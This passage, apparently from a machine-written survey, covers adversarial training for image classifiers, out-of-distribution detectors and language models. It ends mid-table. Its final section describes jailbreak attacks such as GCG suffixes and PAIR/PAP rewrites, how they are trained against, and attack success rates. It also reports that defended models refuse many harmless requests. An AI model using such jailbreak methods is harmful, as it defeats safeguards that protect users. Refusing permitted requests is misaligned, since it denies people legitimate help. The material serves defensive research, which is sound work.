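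Rice and colleagues' remedy was early stopping, keeping the parameters that did best under attack on held-out images. They also tried penalties on large weights and several ways of altering or mixing the training images, but none worked better. Early stopping gives up some clean accuracy, because clean accuracy usually keeps rising after robust accuracy has peaked.

Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, attribute the overfitting to the shape of the network's activation functions. They trained ResNet-18 networks with different activation functions and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD. "Best" refers to the parameters that early stopping would keep, and "last" to those at the end of training.

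| Dataset and units | robust, training images, last | robust, test, last | robust, test, best | clean, test, last | clean, test, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 82.5 | 49.3 | 51.1 | 83.7 | 81.6 |
| CIFAR-10, SiLU | 56.2 | 48.9 | 49.4 | 80.6 | 80.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ReLU | 79.9 | 18.8 | 25.9 | 51.6 | 51.1 |
| CIFAR-100, SiLU | 37.8 | 24.3 | 25.8 | 52.7 | 52.2 |

SiLU shrinks the gap between training and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 33 points to 7, but only because the network does worse on the training images. On CIFAR-100, SiLU prevents a serious decline at the end of training, but a ReLU network with early stopping is just as robust. Low-curvature units therefore seem to make early stopping unnecessary without making a network of this size more robust.

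The explanation that Singla and colleagues give starts from a curved approximation to the score. Suppose the score leads by c at the original image, its gradient has length g, and its largest curvature towards the decision boundary is ν. The Euclidean distance to the boundary is then at least

(g/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

With c = 1 and g = 1, this is close to 1 when there is almost no curvature, 0.73 when ν = 1 and 0.5 when ν = 4. Units with more curvature can produce a more curved score, as Singla and colleagues measured in their trained networks. But the formula concerns robustness in general and doesn't explain why a network would stay robust on training images but lose it on test images.

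A simpler explanation is that there are too few images. In adversarial training, a network has to fit a whole neighbourhood of each image, and Schmidt and colleagues found in theoretical work that this can require far more data than ordinary classification. Besides early stopping, the only remedy that Singla and colleagues report as effective is adding unlabelled images, which fits this explanation. Yu and colleagues, cited by Gonçalves and colleagues, instead blame training labels that allow no uncertainty. An attack can make an image ambiguous, and the network then has to memorise a label that no longer clearly fits. Robey and colleagues, as described earlier, blame the attacker's objective.

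Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove in *S2O* that a network's robust error on new data is at most its robust error on the training data plus a term that depends on how strongly its weights correlate with one another. They add a penalty on these correlations to the training loss. The bound limits the gap between the two errors but can't show what causes it. More than one of these explanations could be true, but the shortage of data has the most direct support, because training on more data shrinks the gap.

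### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far more data and larger networks could take the method. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images and fitted the resulting loss with a formula:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of images. As both grow, the first two terms approach zero and the loss approaches E. In the main version, B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. Extra computation is best used to increase N and D at about the same rate when the images are good, but more of it should go to a larger network when they are poor.

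For perfect synthetic images, the limit E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Reaching human performance, also estimated at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. This is a very long extrapolation, since the largest training run used somewhat more than 10²¹ operations. Three ways of fitting the data gave similar results where they overlapped, but all assume that the same kind of curve continues.

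The ceiling might also arise because some attacked images no longer match their labels. To check, three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network. Bartoldson and colleagues called an image invalid if fewer than two of the four gave the correct label and no person gave it confidently. They found 727 such images. In about 39% of these, the attacked image looked like an object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

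If people correctly classified every image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%. This is surprisingly close to the projected ceiling, but part of the agreement may be luck. The three people also mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions of the 2,629 images, so the attack, which wasn't aimed at people, didn't cause all of their errors. The share of invalid images could also change, because attacks on more robust networks tend to fool people more easily.

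Invalid images explain only part of the current shortfall. Removing them from the test raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%, which still leaves the network 17 points behind.

The 2025 study by Zimmerli and colleagues is less informative about this ceiling, because it used no norm limits and most of its models had no adversarial training. It also found that more data helps slowly. Under its fitted formula, the average success rate of the attacks would fall from about 36% to 23% as the training set grows from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. This may overstate the effect of data, since the models with more data also tended to be larger. Data quality mattered a great deal too. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images as DINOv2 did not quite match its largest version, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to DINOv2's carefully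 selected data.

### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually compare them with earlier robust networks, so readers rarely see how much clean accuracy is lost by making a network robust. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench with that of ordinary ones. The table gives the average difference in percentage points, first from the best ordinary network and then from an ordinary network of the same architecture, where a published figure exists. The last column gives the clean and robust accuracy of the most robust network.

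| Dataset and limit | networks | gap to the best | gap at same architecture | most robust network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | −12.0 | −7.9 | 93.6 / 75.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −4.0 | 95.5 / 87.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | −29.5 | −14.0 | 75.1 / 44.8 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | 78.8 / 62.1 |

The best ordinary network on CIFAR-10 is 99.5% accurate, and the most robust one makes about thirteen times as many errors on clean images. This gap reflects differences in architecture and data as well as the accuracy lost to robustness, but it matters to someone choosing a network.

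Comparing networks with the same architecture comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training. For about half of the networks, Bunzel found no exact match and used a related architecture. Including these substitutes widens the average gap on CIFAR-100 from 14.0 to 17.5 points, but the exact matches are safer to use because at least one of the substitute comparisons looks like a mistake. Bunzel puts the most robust network 20.2 points below its ordinary counterpart, which would make the counterpart 95.3% accurate. The same substitute has exactly that accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a similar architecture reaches only 80.8% on CIFAR-100.

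These averages may still understate the loss of clean accuracy, because many robust networks were trained on web or synthetic images that their ordinary counterparts didn't have. But they may also overstate it, because they include many old networks. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust networks have an average clean accuracy of 93.7%, compared with 87.5% for all 98. One 2024 method, MixedNUTS, combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one and comes within 4.3 points of the best ordinary network.

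### Is the loss inherent?

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem with one strong feature and many weak ones, and proved that the loss of accuracy is unavoidable there, so more data or a larger network would not help. The proof doesn't show that photographs have the same structure.

Results with extra data suggest that much of the loss in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is avoidable. Gowal and colleagues trained the same large architecture with and without extra images, and the extra images raised clean accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1% and robust accuracy from 57.2% to 65.9%. Clean and robust accuracy could not both have improved if the smaller training set had already brought the network to an inherent limit. A shortage of data would also help explain the larger loss on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class, although its classes are also harder to tell apart. But even after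 500 million training samples, clean accuracy was 93.7%, still below the 95% to 96% that ordinary networks of a similar type reach without extra images.

Others blame the perturbation set. Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that the conflict comes from the definition of robust error, which requires the same answer throughout the set even where the true label has become less certain. The invalid images support this, and Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training produce them too. A network trained to call an image a horse when it now looks like a deer may well become worse at recognising real deer. Bunzel's smaller average gap under the Euclidean limit also shows that the loss of accuracy depends on which changes the network must withstand. But the smaller gap doesn't show that the per-value set is wrong, since resisting a weaker attacker would reduce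 accuracy less even if every attacked image kept its true label.

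## Attacking and training a detector's score

A classifier trained on ten kinds of photograph gives one of its ten labels to every input, even a handwritten digit or a picture of fog. Developers can add a detector to catch inputs that are unlike the training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. The detector computes a score g(x) for each input and flags the input as abnormal if the score is above a threshold τ. A common choice is the entropy of the class probabilities, −sum over k of p_k ln p_k, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly across the classes. For the cat photograph, with probabilities of 0.65, 0.29 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.79, out of a maximum of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for three classes.

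### Why the attack has two directions

An attacker can make a detector raise a false alarm on a normal input or miss an abnormal one. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that slows down when its detector flags the road ahead. Raising the score of a clear road makes the car slow down unnecessarily, while lowering the score of a foggy road lets it continue at full speed.

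Suppose a normal input has a score of 0.3, an abnormal one has 0.8, and the attacker can shift either score by 0.4.

| Attack on | normal input | abnormal input | higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.3 | 0.8 | abnormal |
| normal input | 0.7 | 0.8 | abnormal |
| abnormal input | 0.3 | 0.4 | abnormal |
| both | 0.7 | 0.4 | normal |

With a threshold of 0.5, each one-sided attack causes an error. But the scores stay in the right order, so a developer who knew which attack to expect could move the threshold to 0.75 or 0.35. When the attacker changes both inputs, they swap places and no threshold works. For one threshold to classify every input correctly under attack, the lowest attacked score of the abnormal inputs must exceed the highest attacked score of the normal ones:

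min over abnormal x′ and d in S of g(x′ + d) > max over normal x and d in S of g(x + d)

In the example, the two clean scores would have to be more than 0.8 apart.

Real detectors rarely meet this condition, so researchers measure how often the order is right. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input has a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. It is 100% for perfect separation and 50% for a detector that gives every input the same score. An attack can push the AUROC below 50%, making the detector worse than one that ignores its input.

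### The min-max objective for a detector

A detector is a two-class classifier with the margin g(x) − τ for abnormal inputs and τ − g(x) for normal ones. If φ is a surrogate loss that falls as the margin grows, the objective is

min over θ of [ average over normal x of max over d in S of φ(τ − g(x + d)) + λ × average over outliers x′ of max over d in S of φ(g(x′ + d) − τ) ]

where λ sets the weight of the second term. As with the linear classifier, the exact form of φ doesn't affect the worst change. The attacker raises g as far as possible on normal inputs and lowers it as far as possible on abnormal ones. The conflict between a high loss and a wrong decision, which complicates attacks on three or more classes, does not arise if training attacks g itself. Several designs attack something else.

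The second average is also less reliable than the first. The normal training images resemble the normal images the detector will see later, but "abnormal" covers everything else, and the trainer can collect only some of it. A low robust loss on these training outliers is weak evidence that the loss will be low on other kinds of abnormal input.

### An extra class for abnormal inputs

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a classifier to spread its probability evenly over all classes for outliers. It works very well on unaltered images but provides no robustness to attacks. ACET, from 2019, added an attack on the outliers during training.

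ATOM, from 2021, gives the classifier an extra class for abnormal inputs and flags an input when that class's probability is high enough. During training, it attacks some of the outliers to move them closer to the detection boundary but, like ACET, never attacks normal images. A proper test does both, lowering the extra class's probability for abnormal images and raising it for normal ones. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested ATOM in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and a radius of 8/255. The AUROC was 98.3% without an attack, 44.7% when they attacked the abnormal images and 15.6% when they attacked the normal ones. ATOM therefore had some robustness to attacks on abnormal images, which it had trained against, but hardly any to attacks on normal images.

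*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) also uses an extra class but attacks both normal images and outliers in training. It gives every outlier the label K + 1, where K is the number of normal classes, and minimises the usual robust loss over all the images.

The attack used in training maximizes the cross-entropy, while the attack used in testing targets the extra class's score, so the two can select different changes. Suppose the third score for the cat photograph in the opening table belongs to an "abnormal" class instead of to "dog". The training attack would select d₂, which has the largest cross-entropy, 0.86, because it makes the classifier label the cat a fox. But d₂ leaves the abnormal score at −0.5, so an attack on the detector would select d₁, which raises that score to −0.4. Some of the training therefore prevents confusion between normal classes, which detection doesn't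 require. With a single normal class, the two attacks are nearly the same.

The main argument of RODEO, by Mirzaei and colleagues, is that training outliers should be varied and close to the normal data. To see why closeness matters, suppose inputs are points on a line, with normal ones scattered around 0 and abnormal ones around 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can shift an input by 0.5. If the training outliers also scatter around 4, the best boundary is at 2, and the detector misclassifies 6.7% of attacked inputs. If they scatter around 6, the boundary moves to 3, and the detector misses 31% of attacked abnormal inputs. Variety matters because a detector trained only on outliers from one side of the normal data learns nothing about the other side.

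To make suitable outliers, RODEO looks up words close to the name of the normal class, such as "nail" for "screw", and adds negative descriptions such as "broken screw". It then partly covers a normal image with noise and has a generative model remove the noise while steering the image towards one of these words or descriptions. A filter discards results that still look normal.

Mirzaei and colleagues tested RODEO on eleven image collections, including medical scans. In datasets with several classes, they treated each class in turn as normal and the rest as abnormal. The attack was PGD with 1,000 steps and ten random starts, with a radius of 8/255 for small images and 2/255 for large ones. RODEO's average AUROC was 83.7% without an attack and 63.5% with one. Under attack, the best earlier method reached 31.7%. Results under AutoAttack were almost the same as under PGD, which suggests that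 RODEO's robustness isn't specific to PGD. But RODEO did much worse on some collections, such as photographs of industrial products, where its AUROC under attack was 14.9%.

The generated outliers matter most when the normal data are unusual. Replacing them with ordinary ImageNet photographs lowered the AUROC under attack only from 70.2% to 69.3% on CIFAR-10, but from 68.6% to 1.3% on head CT scans. This supports the argument for nearby outliers, though RODEO also depends on an image-and-text model trained on 67 million samples and needs a name for each normal class.

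### A separate discriminator

Azizmalayeri and colleagues found in 2022 that earlier tests had been too easy. Some used a radius of only 1/255, some attacked only normal or only abnormal images, and others attacked the classifier's labels instead of the detector's score. When the researchers attacked the detection score on both kinds of image at 8/255, the best earlier method they tested on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 41.5%.

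Their own method, ATD (adversarially trained discriminator), leaves the class scores out of the detection step. A network already trained for robust classification turns each image into a list of features. A small second network, the discriminator, reads the features and gives a score D, which is high for normal inputs. A third network, the generator, produces artificial features that try to pass as normal. The discriminator maximises

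average over normal x of ln( min over d in S of D(x + d) ) + α × average over outliers x′ of ln( 1 − max over d in S of D(x′ + d) ) + (1 − α) × average over generated features u of ln( 1 − D(u) )

Here the training attack and the test attack both target D. The generated features are not attacked further, because the generator is already trained to produce features that fool the discriminator. Attacking them as well made the results slightly worse.

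With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and eight other datasets as abnormal, ATD's AUROC was 94.3% without an attack, 83.7% with attacks on normal images, 86.2% with attacks on abnormal images and 69.3% with attacks on both. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, its AUROC was 55.3% with attacks on both. RODEO's comparison used a similar set of abnormal datasets and found almost the same figures for ATD, 69.1% and 54.8%. RODEO itself scored 69.5% and 64.7%, about level with ATD on CIFAR-10 and about ten points ahead on CIFAR-100.

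### Training the classifier and the detector together

ALOE, an earlier method, trains one network for both jobs by attacking the cross-entropy with the true label on normal images and the cross-entropy with a uniform distribution on outliers. HALO also trains one network, but follows TRADES in separating clean performance from robustness. Lyons Keenan and colleagues replace the classifier's score with g(x) − τ in the two-class TRADES argument and use entropy for g. With U for the uniform distribution over the K classes,

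D(p, U) = ln K − entropy of p

so moving an outlier's probabilities towards U raises its entropy. The final losses are

- for a normal image: L(f(x), y) + β max over d in S of D(p(x), p(x + d)) + γ L(f(x + 2d), ỹ)
- for an outlier: D(p(x′), U) + β max over d in S of D(p(x′), p(x′ + d))

The last term for normal images uses x + 2d, which doubles the change that the search found. It trains the network to give this input the label ỹ, which is the label an ordinary, non-robust network gives to x + d. This discourages the network from keeping its answer the same far beyond the radius, and is meant to protect accuracy on clean images.

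Training therefore attacks the divergence between the clean and changed outputs, while testing attacks the entropy. Suppose an image has probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. A change that swaps the first two produces a divergence of 2.46 but leaves the entropy at 0.39, so the detector can't detect it. A change that makes all three equal produces a divergence of 0.70 but raises the entropy to its maximum of 1.10. The training search would choose the first change, while someone attacking the detector would choose the second.

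This mismatch is less harmful than it looks. If no permitted change to the input moves the probabilities much, none can move the entropy much either, so the training goal is stricter than detection requires. For an outlier whose output is uniform, any change in the probabilities lowers the entropy, so both attacks lower it.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 and used six other datasets as abnormal inputs. They attacked with 40 steps of PGD. The table shows their AUROC in per cent, averaged over the six datasets.

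| Method | no attack | normal attacked | abnormal attacked | both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| ATOM | 96.7 | 9.5 | 64.6 | 0.5 |
| TRADES, no outliers | 72.0 | 57.6 | 60.5 | 46.1 |
| ALOE | 76.5 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 35.9 |
| ATD | 88.0 | 66.1 | 72.3 | 48.9 |
| HALO | 91.1 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 61.8 |

HALO leads in every column with an attack, but the averages depend heavily on the choice of abnormal data. With both attacks, ATD reached 95.5% on MNIST digits but averaged only 39.6% on the other five datasets, where HALO averaged 58.8%.

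ATD also does worse here than in its own study, partly because its original feature network was trained on extra images. When both methods had the extra images, ATD averaged 59.1% under both attacks and HALO averaged 60.8%. HALO was still well ahead on most datasets other than MNIST, but much of its overall lead in the table comes from comparing the methods without extra data.

More attack steps barely changed HALO's results, and a version of the gradient-free Square Attack was weaker than PGD, so there is little sign of gradient masking. However, the test attack pushes the probabilities towards or away from the uniform distribution, while the detector in the table uses a generalised form of entropy as its score. Attacking that score directly might lower the figures a little.

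Harder data are a bigger problem. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, no method reached 50% on any abnormal dataset when both kinds of image were under attack, and HALO ranged from 24% to 34%. Cutting the number of classes from 100 to 25 helped only modestly, so the number of classes isn't the main cause. But HALO reached 94.3% under both attacks when distinguishing German traffic signs from pictures of textures. RODEO's average of 64.7% on CIFAR-100 is consistent with the results below 50%, because it includes different and often easier abnormal datasets.

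### Searching at test time

The methods so far search for damaging changes during training. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, run a search when the detector is in use. Their method, PRO, works with scores that are high for normal inputs, such as the highest class probability, and replaces the score by the lowest one nearby:

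g\*(x) = min over d in S of g(x + d)

PRO is based on the idea that a network's confidence is more stable around normal images than around abnormal ones. Suppose a normal image has a confidence of 0.95 and an abnormal one has 0.93. If the lowest values nearby are 0.90 and 0.60, the difference grows from 0.02 to 0.30. To look for the lowest value, PRO takes a few steps against the sign of the gradient and keeps the lowest score along the way, including the original one. Each step requires another forward and backward pass for every input.

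Adversarial training should help, because a low robust loss keeps confidence high around normal images. Confidence here is the highest class probability, which is never below the true class's probability. So if the robust loss on normal data is E, the lowest confidence near each normal image averages at least exp(−E). A robust loss of 0.5 would guarantee an average of at least 0.61. There is no similar guarantee for abnormal images if training never used them. PRO relies on abnormal images' scores being easy to move, which HALO is designed to prevent.

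PRO raised the average AUROC of one entropy-based detector from 90.3% to 91.8% with an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and from 92.1% to 95.0% with a robust one. Chen and colleagues call the robust network adversarially trained, but they chose it for its resistance to corruptions such as noise and blur, so the comparison is weak evidence about training against PGD. PRO brought little benefit on ImageNet, and its designers found that scores on normal images also move more when there are many classes.

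These tests used unaltered images, so PRO's results are not comparable with HALO's or RODEO's results under attack. An attacker who knows about the search could look for an abnormal image for which the classifier's confidence stays high throughout its neighbourhood.

### Bounding the score

A certified detector limits how far the score can move under any permitted change. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) uses interval bound propagation to limit a classifier's confidence around abnormal images. For every pair of classes, the method computes an upper bound on how much one class's score can exceed the other's anywhere in the perturbation set. With ten classes, if no score can exceed another by more than 0.97, the confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9 exp(−0.97)) ≈ 22.7%.

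Training minimises the ordinary loss on normal images plus a loss on outliers that grows with the largest of these bounds. For a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, the trained network's confidence is guaranteed to stay below 22.7% if no pixel value changes by more than 0.01.

The outliers came from a huge collection of web images, and some showed objects from the CIFAR-10 classes. Forcing low confidence everywhere near such images would also lower it on normal images. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore apply the worst-case loss only to the easier outliers, for example the 80% with the lowest bounds, and train on the rest unperturbed.

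They report almost no loss of classification accuracy, unlike certified training for class labels. One likely reason is that the network only has to keep its confidence low around outliers, which is easier than giving the right label throughout the neighbourhood of every normal image. The guarantee limits how normal an attacker can make an abnormal image look, but the attacker can still lower the confidence on a normal image and set off a false alarm.

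### Does robustness carry over from one score to another?

An attack on one score often has little effect on another. Azizmalayeri and colleagues separately attacked the class labels and the detection score of the same networks, using CIFAR-10 as the normal data. OSAD in the table is an older method whose inventors had tested it only by attacking the labels.

| Network | attack on | classification accuracy | detection AUROC |
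|---|---|---|---|
| OSAD | labels | 41.9 | 81.3 |
| OSAD | detector | 77.7 | 54.4 |
| ATD | labels | 62.2 | 91.8 |
| ATD | detector | 84.7 | 83.7 |

Testing OSAD's detector with an attack on the labels would overstate its AUROC by 27 points. An attacker who wants a wrong label without triggering the detector would need one change that works against both scores, and this experiment doesn't show how hard that is to find.

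It is less clear whether training for one score protects another. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that robust classification is not enough, using a small network and points in a plane. They placed the normal classes in two squares and the outliers in two others, far enough apart for a perfectly robust solution to exist. A detector trained with attacks on only the normal points could still miss some outliers, and one trained with attacks on only the outliers could still flag some normal points. The detector became fully robust only when it was trained on both attacks.

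Their results on images are more mixed. TRADES and HALO had about the same robust classification accuracy, 48.0% and 47.6%, but attacking both normal and abnormal images left TRADES with an AUROC of 46.3% and HALO with 60.4%. HALO is clearly the better detector, but its AUROC on unaltered images was also much higher, 92.0% against 71.9%, and the attack lowered it by 32 points, compared with 26 for TRADES. Although TRADES was trained without outliers, it resisted attacks on normal and abnormal images about equally well, while the AUROC of outlier exposure without adversarial training fell to zero.

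ATD's components show the same partial transfer. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained the discriminator without attacks but kept the robust feature network, the AUROC under both attacks was 51.1%, compared with 69.3% for the full method. With an ordinary feature network and an adversarially trained discriminator, it was 2.9%. Most of the detector's robustness therefore depended on features trained to protect class labels, although adversarially training the discriminator added another 18 points. This may be because the classifier's and detector's scores are computed from the same features, so an attacker who can barely change the features can barely change either score.

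## Language models and reward models

A language model reads a text, called the prompt, and writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests. In a jailbreak, an attacker rewords such a request, or adds text to it, until the model complies. Developers can use adversarial training here too, with an inner search that looks for a version of the request that draws out a harmful reply and an outer step that trains the model to refuse it.

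### What changes when the input is text

The small changes PGD makes to an image, such as brightening a pixel slightly, have no equivalent in text. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a small gradient step away from that embedding almost always ends at a point that matches no token. An attack on real text must therefore choose among whole tokens. If an attacker may add 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible additions. The best-known attack of this kind, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), may run the model hundreds of thousands of times to find one good suffix.

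The permitted set is also hard to define. Deleting the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a complete rewrite can preserve it. The set should contain every text that makes the same harmful request, but nobody has a formula for that. Researchers instead use sets such as all suffixes of a certain length, all rewrites that another language model produces, or a ball around the embeddings. None of these sets contains the others, so robustness to one does not guarantee robustness to another, as with norm balls.

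### The score under attack

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For each harmful request x in the training data, researchers choose a harmful reply h and a refusal r. The natural score is a margin,

ln p(r | x) − ln p(h | x)

which is negative when the harmful reply is more likely than the refusal. A classifier has a fixed list of classes, but a language model can write an enormous number of replies. A positive margin therefore doesn't make the model safe, because some other harmful reply may be more likely than both.

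Most attacks only raise ln p(h | x), the log-probability of the harmful reply h given the prompt x. As with cross-entropy on images, the change that raises this most may not be the one that makes the harmful reply more likely than the refusal. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) mentions also lowering the refusal's probability but leaves this for later work.

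### Searching among embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues avoid the search over tokens by changing the embeddings directly. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), works as follows:

1. Take a harmful request and convert it into embeddings.
2. Take ten gradient steps that raise ln p(h | x + d), keeping the change to each token's embedding within a Euclidean ball of radius ε.
3. Update the parameters to make the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely on the changed embeddings.
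4. In the same update, train on ordinary requests with good answers.

In symbols, with d\* for the change that the search finds, the objective is

min over θ of the average over harmful requests of [ ln p(h | x + d\*) − ln p(r | x + d\*) ] − the average over ordinary requests of ln p(y | x)

The last term keeps the model useful. Without it, the model could lower the loss by refusing every request. The first part also has no lower limit, because ln p(h) can decrease indefinitely, so Xhonneux and colleagues add cut-offs that keep training from lowering it too far.

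CAT takes 20 forward and backward passes per example, while R2D2, an earlier method from Mazeika and colleagues that trains on GCG suffixes, takes 2,570. The search for attacks is necessary. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma model with the same kind of loss but no attack, the model became no more robust.

They also propose a variant, CAPO, that needs no ordinary requests. It measures how much the margin under attack exceeds the original model's margin on the unchanged prompt. If g is this gain, the loss is

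(g − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.25, the target is a gain of 2, which multiplies the refusal's probability relative to the harmful reply's by about 7.4. A gain above the target raises the loss again, so training is less likely to push the model into refusing everything. A smaller β sets a higher target, and in the experiments it made the model more robust but less useful.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) changes the values at one of the network's intermediate layers instead of the embeddings. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) study a version for language models that act as classifiers, such as content filters. They train on the ordinary loss plus the largest loss within a ball around these intermediate values. They estimate that eight steps of searching for this largest loss take about two-thirds of the computation.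 They cut the total computation by 29.6%, with a moderate loss of robustness, by searching on a copy of the network with a quarter of the units in certain layers removed and training only a small add-on module.

*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) combines changes to the text with changes to its embeddings. Another language model rewrites the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, and the search then explores a ball around the rewritten request's embeddings. By default, half of the training batches use rewritten requests and half use the originals.

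| Method | what the search changes | training loss |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | tokens of a suffix | refusal against harmful reply, plus ordinary requests |
| CAT | embeddings | the same |
| CAPO | embeddings | gain in the margin over the original model |
| LAT for classifiers | values at an intermediate layer | ordinary loss plus worst-case loss |
| MixAT | wording, then embeddings | as for CAT |

### Attacks unlike those in training

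Dékány and colleagues tested these methods on Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, using 40 harmful requests. PAP and PAIR are attacks that rewrite the request. The "any" column gives the share of harmful requests for which at least one of seven tests succeeded. One of those tests was simply asking. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless requests, written to resemble harmful ones, that the model still answered. All figures are percentages.

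| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | any | harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 | 65.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| CAT | 25.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| rewritten requests only | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| MixAT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with some GCG | 0.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

Each method works best against attacks similar to those used in its training. R2D2 stops every GCG suffix but not the rewrites, and training on rewrites alone leaves a model vulnerable to GCG suffixes. Robustness does extend to related attacks, as MixAT trained on PAP rewrites and also withstood PAIR. But an attacker who can try several methods still succeeds against CAT on two-thirds of the requests.

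MixAT also worked on larger models. The "any" figure was 15% for Qwen2.5-14B and 7.5% for Qwen2.5-32B, but after training these models answered only 40% and 47% of the harmless requests, down from about 99%. Much of their robustness may therefore come from refusing anything that looks suspicious. Training Zephyr-7B cost an estimated $11 with MixAT, $20 with CAT and $192 with R2D2. Adding GCG suffixes to MixAT made it several times as expensive.

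Generating fresh attacks during training matters for language models, as it does for images. When Dékány and colleagues instead generated all the attacks in advance against the original model, the "any" figure rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B. (They report both 12.5% and 15% for normal MixAT training on Zephyr-7B, a difference of one request.)

These measurements depend heavily on how researchers run the attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests against R2D2 and 10% against CAT, while Dékany and colleagues report 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against the released CAT model. The models may also learn shortcuts from the wording of the training requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered harmful requests that began with "Could you please".

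### Why should a ball of embeddings help with real text?

The radius in CAT is 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding, so the ball around a token rarely contains another token and never contains a prompt with 20 extra tokens. Robustness throughout the ball therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to a suffix attack, and CAT's protection needs another explanation.

Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only about four models, all versions of Gemma trained with CAPO.

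Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, prove a theorem for a much simpler model, a linear transformer. (Transformers are the networks behind most language models, and the linear version leaves out most of their nonlinear parts.) The prompt is a list of N solved regression problems followed by an unsolved one, and the model must predict the missing answer. During training, the attacker may move the embedding of each solved problem by up to ε. At test time, the attacker instead changes the last M problems themselves, by up to ρ each, which stands in for a harmful suffix. Up to constant factors, the error under this attack is at most

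(1 + Mρ²/N²) × (sum of σ_i⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

The σ_i are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. If there are two singular values, both equal to 1, the fraction falls from 2 without adversarial training to 1 at ε = 1 and 0.12 at ε = 2. So training on a larger ball of embeddings lowers the bound on the error from changes to the input itself.

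The proof assumes that training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, starts from parameters with a special form and follows the gradient in infinitely small steps. It also assumes that the embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs. This condition is mild if the inputs represent each token by its position in the vocabulary, since vocabularies usually have more entries than embeddings have dimensions.

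The radius also matters only relative to the size of the embeddings. Doubling both ε and all the singular values leaves the fraction unchanged, and the theorem doesn't determine how training with a larger ε changes the singular values. The error it covers is a wrong numerical prediction, and its attacker can change examples only by a limited amount, whereas a real suffix can contain any tokens. The theorem therefore gives one mechanism by which the transfer could happen, but it isn't a proof about jailbreaks.

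The bound is smallest when the singular values are neither very large nor very small. With values of 2 and 0.5 instead of 1 and 1, the fraction at ε = 1 is 15 instead of 1. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to CAT,

β × sum of (σ_i − average σ)²

and call the result ER-CAT. They tested it with six attacks, whose average success rate appears below in per cent. "Win rate" is how often another language model preferred the trained model's answers to those of a fixed reference model.

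| Model | attack success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | win rate: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
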